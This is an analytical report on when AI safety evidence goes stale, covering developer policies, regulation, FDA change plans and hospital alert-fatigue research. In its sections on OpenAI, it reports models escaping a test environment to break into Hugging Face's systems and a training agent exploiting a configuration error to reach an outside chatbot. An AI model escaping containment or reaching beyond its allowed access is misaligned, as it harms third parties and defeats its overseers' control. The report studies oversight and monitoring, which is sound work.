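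Anthropic's history shows why a company might prefer looser rules. Its original policy required new evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. Anthropic reported that the delay had let its teams improve the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is reasonable, because a hurried test that misses what a model can do gives false comfort. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy and introduced its current Risk Reports.

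But without an exact rule, it is harder for outsiders to check whether a company renewed its evidence late. Anthropic could report a three-day delay because the policy set a deadline. Outsiders can't tell in the same way whether, or by how much, the company was late in deciding that a system had become "significantly more capable". An automated tool would raise a similar problem, because its designers would have to choose a number for "significantly" and so make the judgement that the policy leaves to senior staff.

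A fixed date can supplement judgement by ensuring a review even when nobody judged a change important. Both companies have something like this in their cycles of three to six months, but OpenAI's exemptions weaken its version. If the company always has a more capable model due within a month, it can skip the six-monthly update every time. The evidence for a model whose capabilities haven't changed can also be out of date, because its users or the state of knowledge may have changed. The rule about undermined justifications would still apply in those cases, but only after somebody had noticed the problem.

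### Who signs, and what stops automatically

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. If the company's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

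Outside review is required in fewer cases. The policy requires it when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research organisation, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. The trust can also request a review. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

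Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite that framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, August 2026). The breach happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

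In November, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves from research to use by employees to public release, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. Before employees use a model in their ordinary work, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more tests and looks again at the alerts from internal use. The company has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

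These reviews call for new evidence when there is a change in who can use the model, which is one of the changes most likely to make old evidence outdated. They are less suited to changes within a stage. For example, a chatbot that is already public doesn't enter a new stage when it gains a web browser, so something else has to prompt the review.

The same problem is harder during training, because the weights change continually. OpenAI argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. Under such a rule, the developer would have to justify the next stretch of training instead of relying on the approval it gave at the start. OpenAI was still writing the framework for implementing this.

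New evidence can also make a developer reassess a model. OpenAI at first believed that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. People then ordered and interpreted more tests, and in September 2026 OpenAI concluded that the model did reach that level and needed stronger safeguards, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI does let software stop some work without human approval. If a model in training reaches the internet, the system calls security staff and pauses the job. An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why speed matters. An agent in training exploited a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表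 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

This automatic pause responds to a model crossing a network boundary, which software can detect with some confidence. It doesn't judge whether a test result still supports a claim. The pause is also easy to reverse if the alarm was false, whereas wrongly keeping an old test result could leave a dangerous model on sale for months. So although OpenAI trusts software to stop a training job, we can't conclude that it should trust software to decide that old evidence is still valid.

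### What the law requires

OpenAI's broad trigger comes largely from the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its examples of undermined justifications go beyond OpenAI's three and include developments that cast doubt on the validity of earlier evaluations, which would cover the unreliable grader in the table. Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report should complete the update before putting the changed model on the market.

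The code also lets developers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed in full. Roughly, the new model must introduce no new ways of causing serious harm, score no higher on quick capability tests, and have no known differences that could be expected to raise the risk. This is a legal form of reusing old evidence for a new model. The condition about known differences is important because capability scores might not reflect a change such as retraining that made the model refuse less often. The developer would then have to recognise the added risk without help from the scores.

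California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't say how large a modification must be to count as substantial, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide. This is sensible because numbers set by lawmakers go out of date quickly, but it lets a company decide when its own duty to report applies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet both SB 53 and the EU code, sets no numerical threshold for model changes.

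Two other state laws rely mainly on documents, incident reports and set dates. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 report by the news site The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

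An incident report comes too late to prevent the incident, and a yearly audit will usually come after the changes it examines. But an auditor could compare the record of model changes with the record of reassessments and ask about any change that didn't lead to a reassessment. Tools that track evidence would make this much easier if they record the changes they didn't flag as well as those they did.

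### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves more room for automation in updates to medical software. A company that sells a device containing AI can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the changes it describes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

The FDA's guidance of December 2024 sets out three parts of such a plan:

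- a description of the changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for developing and testing them, including the results that a changed device must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control those risks.

For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan would state in advance which images the company will test it on and how many tumours it must find. If the retrained program finds fewer, the company can't release the update under the plan.

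Under the FDA plan, people still make the difficult judgement, but they make it before the change, when nobody is waiting to release anything. The work left after the change is mostly comparing results with limits set earlier, which software can do well. Zhao's pipeline, with its written policy and its "go" or "no go", resembles this comparison. The large difference is that an outside regulator has examined the FDA plan, while an AI developer would normally write and approve the pipeline's policy itself.

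An AI developer could adopt the method for narrow, repeated changes. A plan for a misuse filter might allow weekly retraining on newly discovered attacks if fewer than 1% of attacks succeed in each of two test sets, a fixed set of old attacks and a fresh set of new ones, and the model behind the filter stays the same. If an update met these conditions, the developer could release it without a meeting.

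The method is poorly suited to a new general-purpose model. A tumour detector has a stated medical purpose, and authorised changes must stay within it, but nobody can list in advance what a new language model will be able to do. A plan that allowed "further improvements to general capability" would specify almost nothing, and its tests would cover only the dangers people had already thought of.

### Faster releases

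The pace of releases makes automation tempting. On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. That is about one model every 12 days. At that pace, a six-month review cycle would span about 15 releases. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days, and at Google DeepMind's pace two more models would come out during that period.

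In 2025 OpenAI wrote that more frequent releases required "scalable evaluations", backed by occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still worked. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it built an automated red-teaming system for its biological weapons filters. Its goal was a system at least as good at finding ways past the filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. It declared the goal met in October 2026.

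Automating a test can make it unnecessary to automate the decision about whether an old result still counts. If a red-team test costs little and runs overnight, the developer can repeat it after every change instead of asking whether last month's result still holds. The developer still has to ask this about evidence that people produce slowly, such as the trial with novice users in the earlier example. Tracing tools matter least for cheap tests, so it would be a pity if companies used them mostly for those.

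Checking by hand is also less work than it may seem. If a reviewer needs half an hour to decide whether a new model affects each of the 200 evidence items in the earlier safety case, one release takes 100 hours, and four releases in seven weeks take 400. Two full-time reviewers could do that, and a dozen could manage even at half a day per item. These figures are invented, and people with the right expertise are scarce, but a company that trains frontier models can afford a dozen salaries. Time is the harder constraint, since repeating a human trial can take weeks however many reviewers the company hires.

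A developer can also respond by slowing down. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI accepts that its stronger evidence requirements delay releases. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Neither step removes the commercial pressure, but both show that a company can time its releases to suit its evidence.

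### How older industries coped

Older safety-critical industries had far more time between changes, and they still automated little of this work. The 2016 survey by de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, which supplied the five levels of automation described earlier, had 97 respondents. When a safety case changed, 56.1% worked out the effects on the evidence entirely by hand, and 68.1% did so when assumptions about the system's operation changed.

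The second figure matters more for AI because a tool based on system parts most easily misses changes in operating assumptions, such as when an assistant tested offline gains a browser. These industries were also more likely to leave such changes entirely to people. That may have been wise, or it may only mean that nobody had written the assumptions in a form software could read.

In the survey, more automation was not clearly associated with fewer difficulties. This is weak evidence against the tools, because the organisations with the largest and most complex safety cases had the most reason to buy them. A fair test would give similar teams the same model change, some with a tool and some without, and count the stale evidence each team found. The survey is also a decade old, and its respondents worked with aircraft, trains and similar systems, where an engineer could usually name the part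 that had changed. It still shows that a manual process could persist for years in industries that took safety seriously, and it gives AI developers no reason to assume that buying a tool will make the work easier.

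## False flags, alert fatigue and overrides

A tool that tracks safety evidence helps only if reviewers act on its flags, and they may stop doing so if most of the flags are wrong. Few researchers have studied this at AI developers, but hospitals have had a similar problem for more than twenty years with clinical decision support, software that warns or advises clinicians, for example when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Clinicians dismiss most of its warnings. Many of these dismissals are correct, and some alerts improve care even though clinicians usually dismiss them.

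### Fatigue is not the same as overriding

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after exposure to many that were irrelevant or repeated. An override is a person's decision to proceed against an alert, whether rightly or wrongly. For example, a doctor might read a warning that a patient is allergic to a drug, see that the patient took it last month without a reaction, and prescribe it anyway. That doctor has overridden the alert but shows no sign of fatigue. Another doctor might be fatigued but never override an alert, because they click "accept" on every one without reading it.

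*Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* (2012) quotes a definition of alert fatigue in which alerts use up so much time and mental energy that clinicians wrongly override relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites. Some failed to notice alerts. Others recognised an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading further, which one doctor compared to playing "whack-a-mole". Others read the alerts but found it tiring to work out what they meant. No doctor reported being fatigued by every alert or by none. Fatigue varied with workload, time of day and type of alert.

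The doctors still found some alerts useful even when they dismissed them quickly, because a glance reminded them of something. Newton and colleagues therefore argue that override rates and response times are poor measures of fatigue by themselves. Their study was small and relied on doctors' accounts of their own behaviour, so we can't use it to estimate how common each kind of fatigue is.

### Why people stop responding

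Researchers offer three main explanations for alert fatigue. People may be overloaded with more alerts than they have the time and attention to handle. They may have learned from false alarms that an alert is probably wrong, which is often called the "cry wolf" effect. Or they may respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times, even if it is accurate and they have time to read it.

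A tool that flags outdated safety evidence could cause all of these problems. Retraining a model might trigger 150 flags in one morning and overload a small team. If nearly all of last month's flags were false, the team would have good reason to distrust the new ones. And if every round of fine-tuning triggered a flag on the same trial with novice users, reviewers might stop noticing that flag. The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiring more reviewers would relieve overload, but it wouldn't restore trust in a tool that is usually wrong.

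Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested some of these ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

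Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept the reminders, but each additional reminder a clinician received per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting any one of them. If that proportion held, three extra reminders would reduce the likelihood to about a third of what it was (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). This suggests that many alerts at once are a bigger problem than a heavy patient load.

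Acceptance also fell by 10% for every rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. This result is harder to interpret because Ancker and colleagues had too many alerts to judge each one, so they used these repeats as a rough substitute for uninformative alerts. A clinician who ignored a repeat might have been overloaded, learned that repeats were useless, or remembered settling the matter earlier.

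Earlier decisions tended to persist. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. For safety evidence, the risk is that a reviewer who mistakenly dismisses a flag once will keep dismissing it when it recurs.

The study found little sign that acceptance of alerts falls with time alone. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, and later in the season more patients had probably already been vaccinated at another clinic. Six reminders are a small sample, but Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

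Ancker and colleagues consider the cry wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less responsive, well established in other settings. One of the Australian doctors described constant repetition as the "boy who cried wolf", and others had become suspicious of alerts in general after seeing many irrelevant ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of devices that track pulse, breathing and similar signs, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting. In some cases people deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms because the alarms had previously exhausted the nurses. These alarms differ from prescribing alerts, but the pattern is similar.

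False flags can also make reviewers distrust accurate ones. If a tool raises a false flag every time someone renames a filter, reviewers may pay less attention when it flags a trial that really has become stale.

One theory is that this distrust works through probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it has proved right. Someone who has learned that one alert in ten is worth acting on will act on about one in ten. This is a bad strategy for anyone who can't tell which alerts are worth acting on.

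### When most flags are wrong

Like the AI judge in the earlier example, a fairly accurate tool can raise far more false flags than correct ones, because most evidence remains valid after most changes. Here is another invented example, which also follows what reviewers do with the flags. A safety case has 200 evidence items, and the developer makes five changes to the model. The tool checks every item after every change, which makes 1,000 checks, and in 20 of them the item is truly stale. The tool catches 95% of stale items and wrongly flags 20% of valid ones:

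- Correct flags: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False flags: 0.20 × 980 = 196
- Share of flags that are right: 19 / 215 ≈ 9%

Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the flags regardless of whether they are correct. They then act on about 2 of the 19 correct flags. That leaves about 18 of the 20 stale items still counted as evidence, including the one the tool missed.

The flags contained useful information, which the reviewers disregarded. A flagged item was more than four times as likely to be stale as an item picked at random (9% against 2%), and the 785 checks without a flag included only one stale item.

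A more precise tool might catch the same 95% of stale items but wrongly flag only 2% of valid ones. It would raise about 20 false flags instead of 196, so about half of its 39 flags would be correct. Whether this helps depends on how the reviewers respond. The table shows how many of the 20 stale items remain after review.

| What reviewers do | Noisy tool (20% of valid items flagged) | Precise tool (2% of valid items flagged) |
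|---|---|---|
| Investigate every flag | 1 | 1 |
| Act on flags as often as flags are right | 18 | 11 |
| Dismiss 90% of flags at random | 18 | 18 |

The precise tool makes no difference if reviewers keep dismissing 90% of flags out of habit. Reviewers who adjust by probability matching dismiss half of the flags without knowing which ones are correct, so they still leave more than half of the stale items in place. They would do much better to investigate all 39 flags.

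The example also complicates the case for sound tools such as GSN-IA, which accept false flags to avoid missing affected items. A less sensitive tool might catch only 80% of stale items but wrongly flag just 2% of valid ones. If reviewers investigate every flag, they find 19 stale items with the noisy tool and 16 with the less sensitive one. But if they investigate only 10% of the noisy tool's flags and half of the less sensitive tool's, they find about 2 and 8 respectively. A developer can't tell which tool is better without knowing how often its reviewers would investigate each tool's flags.

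The log of overrides won't reveal that behaviour. A perfect reviewer who investigated all 215 flags from the noisy tool would dismiss the 196 false ones, giving an override rate of 91%. The careless reviewer has almost the same rate, 90%, but leaves 18 stale items in the safety case, while the perfect reviewer would leave one.

Checking whether the overrides were correct wouldn't help much either. About 91% of the careless reviewer's dismissals would be right, because 91% of the flags were false. The developer would have to count how many of the correct flags the reviewer acted on.

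### Override rates in hospitals

Papers on alert fatigue often report that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. Ancker and colleagues take this range from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*. The range shows how much results varied for prescribing software from 2006 or earlier, not a typical override rate. According to Ancker and colleagues, the review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

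Later research gives a very similar range. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) reports one of the lower rates, 60% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts in American primary care, where the alerts had been screened to limit unimportant ones. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three heart wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that 92% of 7,098 alerts were overridden.

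Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found an even higher override rate in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023 and overrode 98.9% of them. Many of the alerts were probably false alarms, since 70% were for a drug that the patient had received before. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest were for related drugs.

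But the prescribers seem to have made little distinction between good and bad alerts. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. The rate was 98.5% for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for other reactions. If they had weighed each alert, these rates would probably have differed more. Doctors at the hospital also told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expected a false alert and chose a meaningless reason for dismissing it, so a logged reason doesn't show that anyone thought about the alert.

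In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of overrides to be appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. These differences probably reflect the alerts, the patients and the experts' criteria, so an AI developer couldn't use any single figure to predict how many overrides will be right.

Results also depend on which clinicians are studied. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, but all 496 came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

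### Bad alerts or careless clinicians?

Many researchers argue that a high override rate reflects problems with the alerts more than with the clinicians. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best evidence for this view because it assessed both the alerts and the doctors' responses. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patient records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital and found only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate. The hospital's doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers considered 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

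On these figures, the software was clearly at fault, but the doctors also handled the few appropriate alerts badly, wrongly overriding 15 of 28. Someone who overrode all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right 92.7% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors. As in the invented example, the doctors' high overall score is therefore almost no evidence of whether they were paying attention.

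Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors frequently overrode, so the alerts were probably worse than average. The reviewers often disagreed before discussing a case, especially about whether a doctor's response was appropriate. With only 28 appropriate alerts, a few different judgements would have changed the result noticeably.

Park and colleagues also found that the software's log undercounted overrides. In 182 of the 382 cases, the log showed that the doctor had changed the order after the alert, but in at least 155 of these the doctor had still gone against the alert, often by entering the same prescription again within 48 hours. Overrides of flags on safety evidence could be undercounted in the same way if a reviewer marked a test for repetition, which would look like accepting the flag, but the team kept relying on the old result.

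### Harm after wrong overrides

Inappropriate overrides are associated with harm to patients. An intensive-care study reviewed by Poly and colleagues found 16.5 adverse drug events (harms from medicines) per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the US government patient-safety site PSNet, describes another intensive-care study that found far fewer events, only seven among more than 47,000 overridden alerts. These were also more likely after inappropriate overrides.

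The two studies' results differ so much that the studies probably examined different kinds of overrides or differed in how thoroughly they looked for harm. Both found that wrong overrides are riskier than right ones, but neither can prove that the overrides caused the harm. Patients whose doctors take more risks with drugs may be sicker to begin with. An expert who knows that a patient was harmed may also judge the override more harshly.

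Most patients in the first study had no recorded harm, even after clinicians inappropriately overrode alerts. This makes it hard to learn from mistakes, because a clinician who ignores a correct alert will usually see nothing go wrong and may conclude the alert was false.

AI developers could face a worse version of this problem. If a reviewer dismisses a correct flag, the evidence is stale, but the model may still be safe. If it isn't, the consequences may not appear for months, or nobody may connect them with the flag. Reviewers could therefore come to distrust a tool that was often right. Whether an incident followed is a poor test of whether a dismissed flag was correct, because the flag concerned the evidence, not the model.

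### Alerts that work despite being overridden

A randomised trial gives the clearest reason not to equate a high override rate with failure. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned doctors in 15 primary care clinics to receive or not receive alerts about patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alerts recommended starting or adjusting a drug.

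The doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. Yet 49.9% of patients in the alert group received care that matched the recommendations, compared with 34.6% in the other group, and their blood pressure fell significantly more. The most common reason for overriding was that the doctor would measure the patient's blood pressure again. Some doctors seem to have dismissed the alert, thought about it and acted on it later, outside the alert window. If the researchers had looked only at the clicks, they would have underestimated the benefit.

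The alerts also caused some mistakes. Each alert came with an order already selected, and in four cases a doctor appears to have signed the order by accident.

A tool for safety evidence could have similar indirect benefits. A reviewer might dismiss a flag on an old red-team test but remember it a week later when planning the next round. To detect such effects, a developer would have to compare how well teams with and without the tool maintain their evidence.

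Careful design also seems to help. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024) tested alerts about two blood thinners. The clinicians who would receive the alerts helped develop them. Prescribers changed the prescription in 34.2% of 243 cases. But every prescriber in the trial received some form of alert, so nobody knows how many would have corrected the prescription without one.

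Only 6.6% of the alerts were false alarms in the technical sense, mostly because the software couldn't read a dose typed as ordinary text. Prescribers still left about two-thirds of the prescriptions unchanged, possibly because the alerts enforced the instructions on the drug's label, and a doctor may have a good reason to depart from the label for a particular patient. So even a technically correct alert may not be useful to the prescriber.

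Alerts may also work better when they go to someone whose job is to check them. Robert, Cuvelier and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied a hospital in Lille where the software sent its alerts to pharmacists instead of the prescribing doctors. The alerts didn't interrupt anyone. The pharmacists logged in to read them, decided which ones mattered and contacted the doctor.

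Over 22 months, the pharmacists judged that 29.6% of 3,612 technically valid alerts called for action, and doctors accepted 65.3% of their recommendations. About four alerts in five led to no change in treatment, but the rest led to about 32 changes a month. These results suggest that alerts can be worth having even if only a modest share are useful, as long as someone has time to sort through them. The study wasn't a controlled trial, so it doesn't prove that pharmacists handle alerts better than doctors do.

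The largest reported benefits are harder to attribute to alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) cites early studies in which serious medication errors fell by 55% to 83% after hospitals introduced computerised ordering. Computerised ordering also replaces handwriting, which prevents many errors before any alert appears, so the figures are good evidence for the whole system but don't show how much the warnings contributed.

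### How far the hospital evidence carries over

The biggest difference between a doctor and a safety reviewer is how much time they have to check each alert. In the invented example, the noisy tool raises 43 flags per model change. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each, that takes about 22 hours, while judging all 200 evidence items by hand would take 100. So even a tool whose flags are wrong 91% of the time could save most of the work and still flag 95% of the stale evidence.

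With a change every 12 days, the tool would raise about 1,300 flags a year. The typical clinician in the New York study received about 1,000 drug alerts and 4,200 reminders in a year and had to handle them while treating patients. A safety reviewer could instead set aside time for the flags. But if the company allowed only two hours per change because it had the tool, the reviewer would have less than three minutes for each flag and would soon be working under conditions much like those clinicians'.

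The Australian doctors also described problems that don't depend on time pressure. They gave lower priority to alerts that went to a whole team, because each person could assume somebody else would respond. New doctors learned to click alerts away by watching colleagues do it. Some also assumed an automated message was less urgent than a request from a person. All of this could easily happen at an AI company if flags arrived in a shared channel and senior engineers openly treated them as a nuisance.

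Safety reviewers also have less evidence than doctors when they dismiss a flag. A doctor can often see from the patient's record that the patient has taken the drug safely before. After a round of fine-tuning, a reviewer may have no comparable record for the new model until someone repeats the test. A reviewer's quick override could therefore be little more than a guess, even when a doctor's would be reasonable.

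## Missed changes and trust in a silent tool

A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag has at least seen it, but when a tool misses stale evidence, the reviewer may take the lack of a flag as proof that the evidence still holds. In experiments, people with an automated aid often overlooked problems the aid didn't flag, even though they did better overall than people without one. One hospital discovered that some of its alerts had been failing for years.

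### Acting on flags and trusting silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning system gives a warning, from reliance, which means behaving as if nothing is wrong when it gives none. A reviewer who repeats a test because the tool flagged it is complying, and one who leaves an unflagged test alone is relying on the tool.

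Ideally, compliance would depend on how often flags are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. These rates can differ greatly for the same tool. In the earlier example, the noisy tool's flags were mostly wrong, but its silence was almost always right.

People don't always keep reliance and compliance separate. In the experiment described in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, how often the alerts were right also affected reliance when it was measured by what people did, but not people's own ratings of their confidence. But in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, which studied 88 people handling a flight task and a signalling system together, the rate of false alarms affected compliance but not reliance.

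If false alarms do make people less willing to trust a tool's silence, reviewers would probably trust the less sensitive tool from the earlier example more than the noisy one, because it raises few false flags. But it also misses four stale items instead of one.

Automation complacency means that people check a process less because they believe an automated tool is monitoring it. For example, a reviewer might never open the test reports that the tool didn't flag. Automation bias means that people rely on a tool's output instead of looking for information themselves or using their own judgement. A reviewer shows this bias if they open an unflagged report, see that the test no longer matches the system, and keep the report because the tool didn't flag it.

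Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains both complacency and bias partly through attention. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately before then. According to the review, complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. A safety reviewer who also has to prepare a release is in that position.

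### When an automated aid says nothing

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They also had to press the right button for each of 100 events, when their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid could fail.

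The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aid gave a wrong instruction on each of another six events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), although the map or gauges contradicted them.

But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If errors on those 12 events had mattered twice as much as errors on the rest, the aid would have done more harm than good. The net effect of a tool for safety evidence similarly depends on whether it misses minor items or the tests that support the most serious claims.

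The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they didn't rely on it because of an inflated view of its accuracy. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, but it suggests that telling reviewers a tool is imperfect may not be enough to make them check for themselves.

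In a second experiment, Skitka's group had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, all with an imperfect aid. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid didn't announce, though about half missed none. Neither having a partner, nor extra training, nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction significantly changed the number of missed events. But training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59.

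Professional pilots made similar mistakes with false warnings. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though they had other indicators to check. They later said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. This is a failure of compliance rather than reliance, but it shows that people can know a rule and still not follow it.

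Safety reviewers may miss more or less than 41% of unflagged stale evidence, because their task differs from the students'. The students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while also controlling a joystick, whereas a reviewer may have days. But the students only had to glance at a gauge that was always right. A reviewer who doubts an unflagged trial may have to read a long report or repeat the trial, which gives the reviewer more reason to accept the lack of a flag without checking.

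### Hospital alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

People who rely on silence also assume that the tool still works. In February 2013 Adam Wright, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was demonstrating the hospital's alert software using a reminder about amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can disturb the thyroid gland. The software should have suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had gone a year without one, but no reminder appeared for several test patients.

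*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traced the fault to November 2009, when the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the reminder, so it kept searching for code 40. The hospital fixed the fault the day after the demonstration, more than three years after the code changed.

The fault was hard to notice because the reminder never stopped completely. Patients who already took amiodarone kept the old code, so their doctors still received reminders. New patients had the new code, but their reminders weren't due until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect at first. After that, reminders slowly became rarer as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 reminders failed to appear, about 29% of the number expected. Fewer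 patients than that were affected, because one patient could trigger the same reminder many times.

The discovery led the team to plot how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. They found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had not appeared for much of 2009 to 2011, and they estimated that the fault lasted 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the child's gender and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should count. No child could meet those conditions, so the reminder stopped appearing.

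The team struggled to find out who had changed what. The hospital's change log, which staff filled in by hand, had no entry for this reminder since 2006. The automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes. Somebody had eventually removed the extra conditions, also without recording it. An AI developer whose evidence tool kept similarly unreliable records would have trouble working out which past decisions had relied on a broken rule.

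Staff were much quicker to notice faults that produced too many alerts. One software upgrade caused about 859,000 unwanted alerts, including suggestions that a healthy two-month-old boy should have a mammogram and a cholesterol test, and users complained immediately. In another case, an outside service that classified drugs failed, and doctors received reminders to prescribe drugs that their patients already took. Users reported this almost at once, although the hospital needed several weeks to find and fix the cause. Missing alerts are harder to notice because a doctor may not know that one was due.

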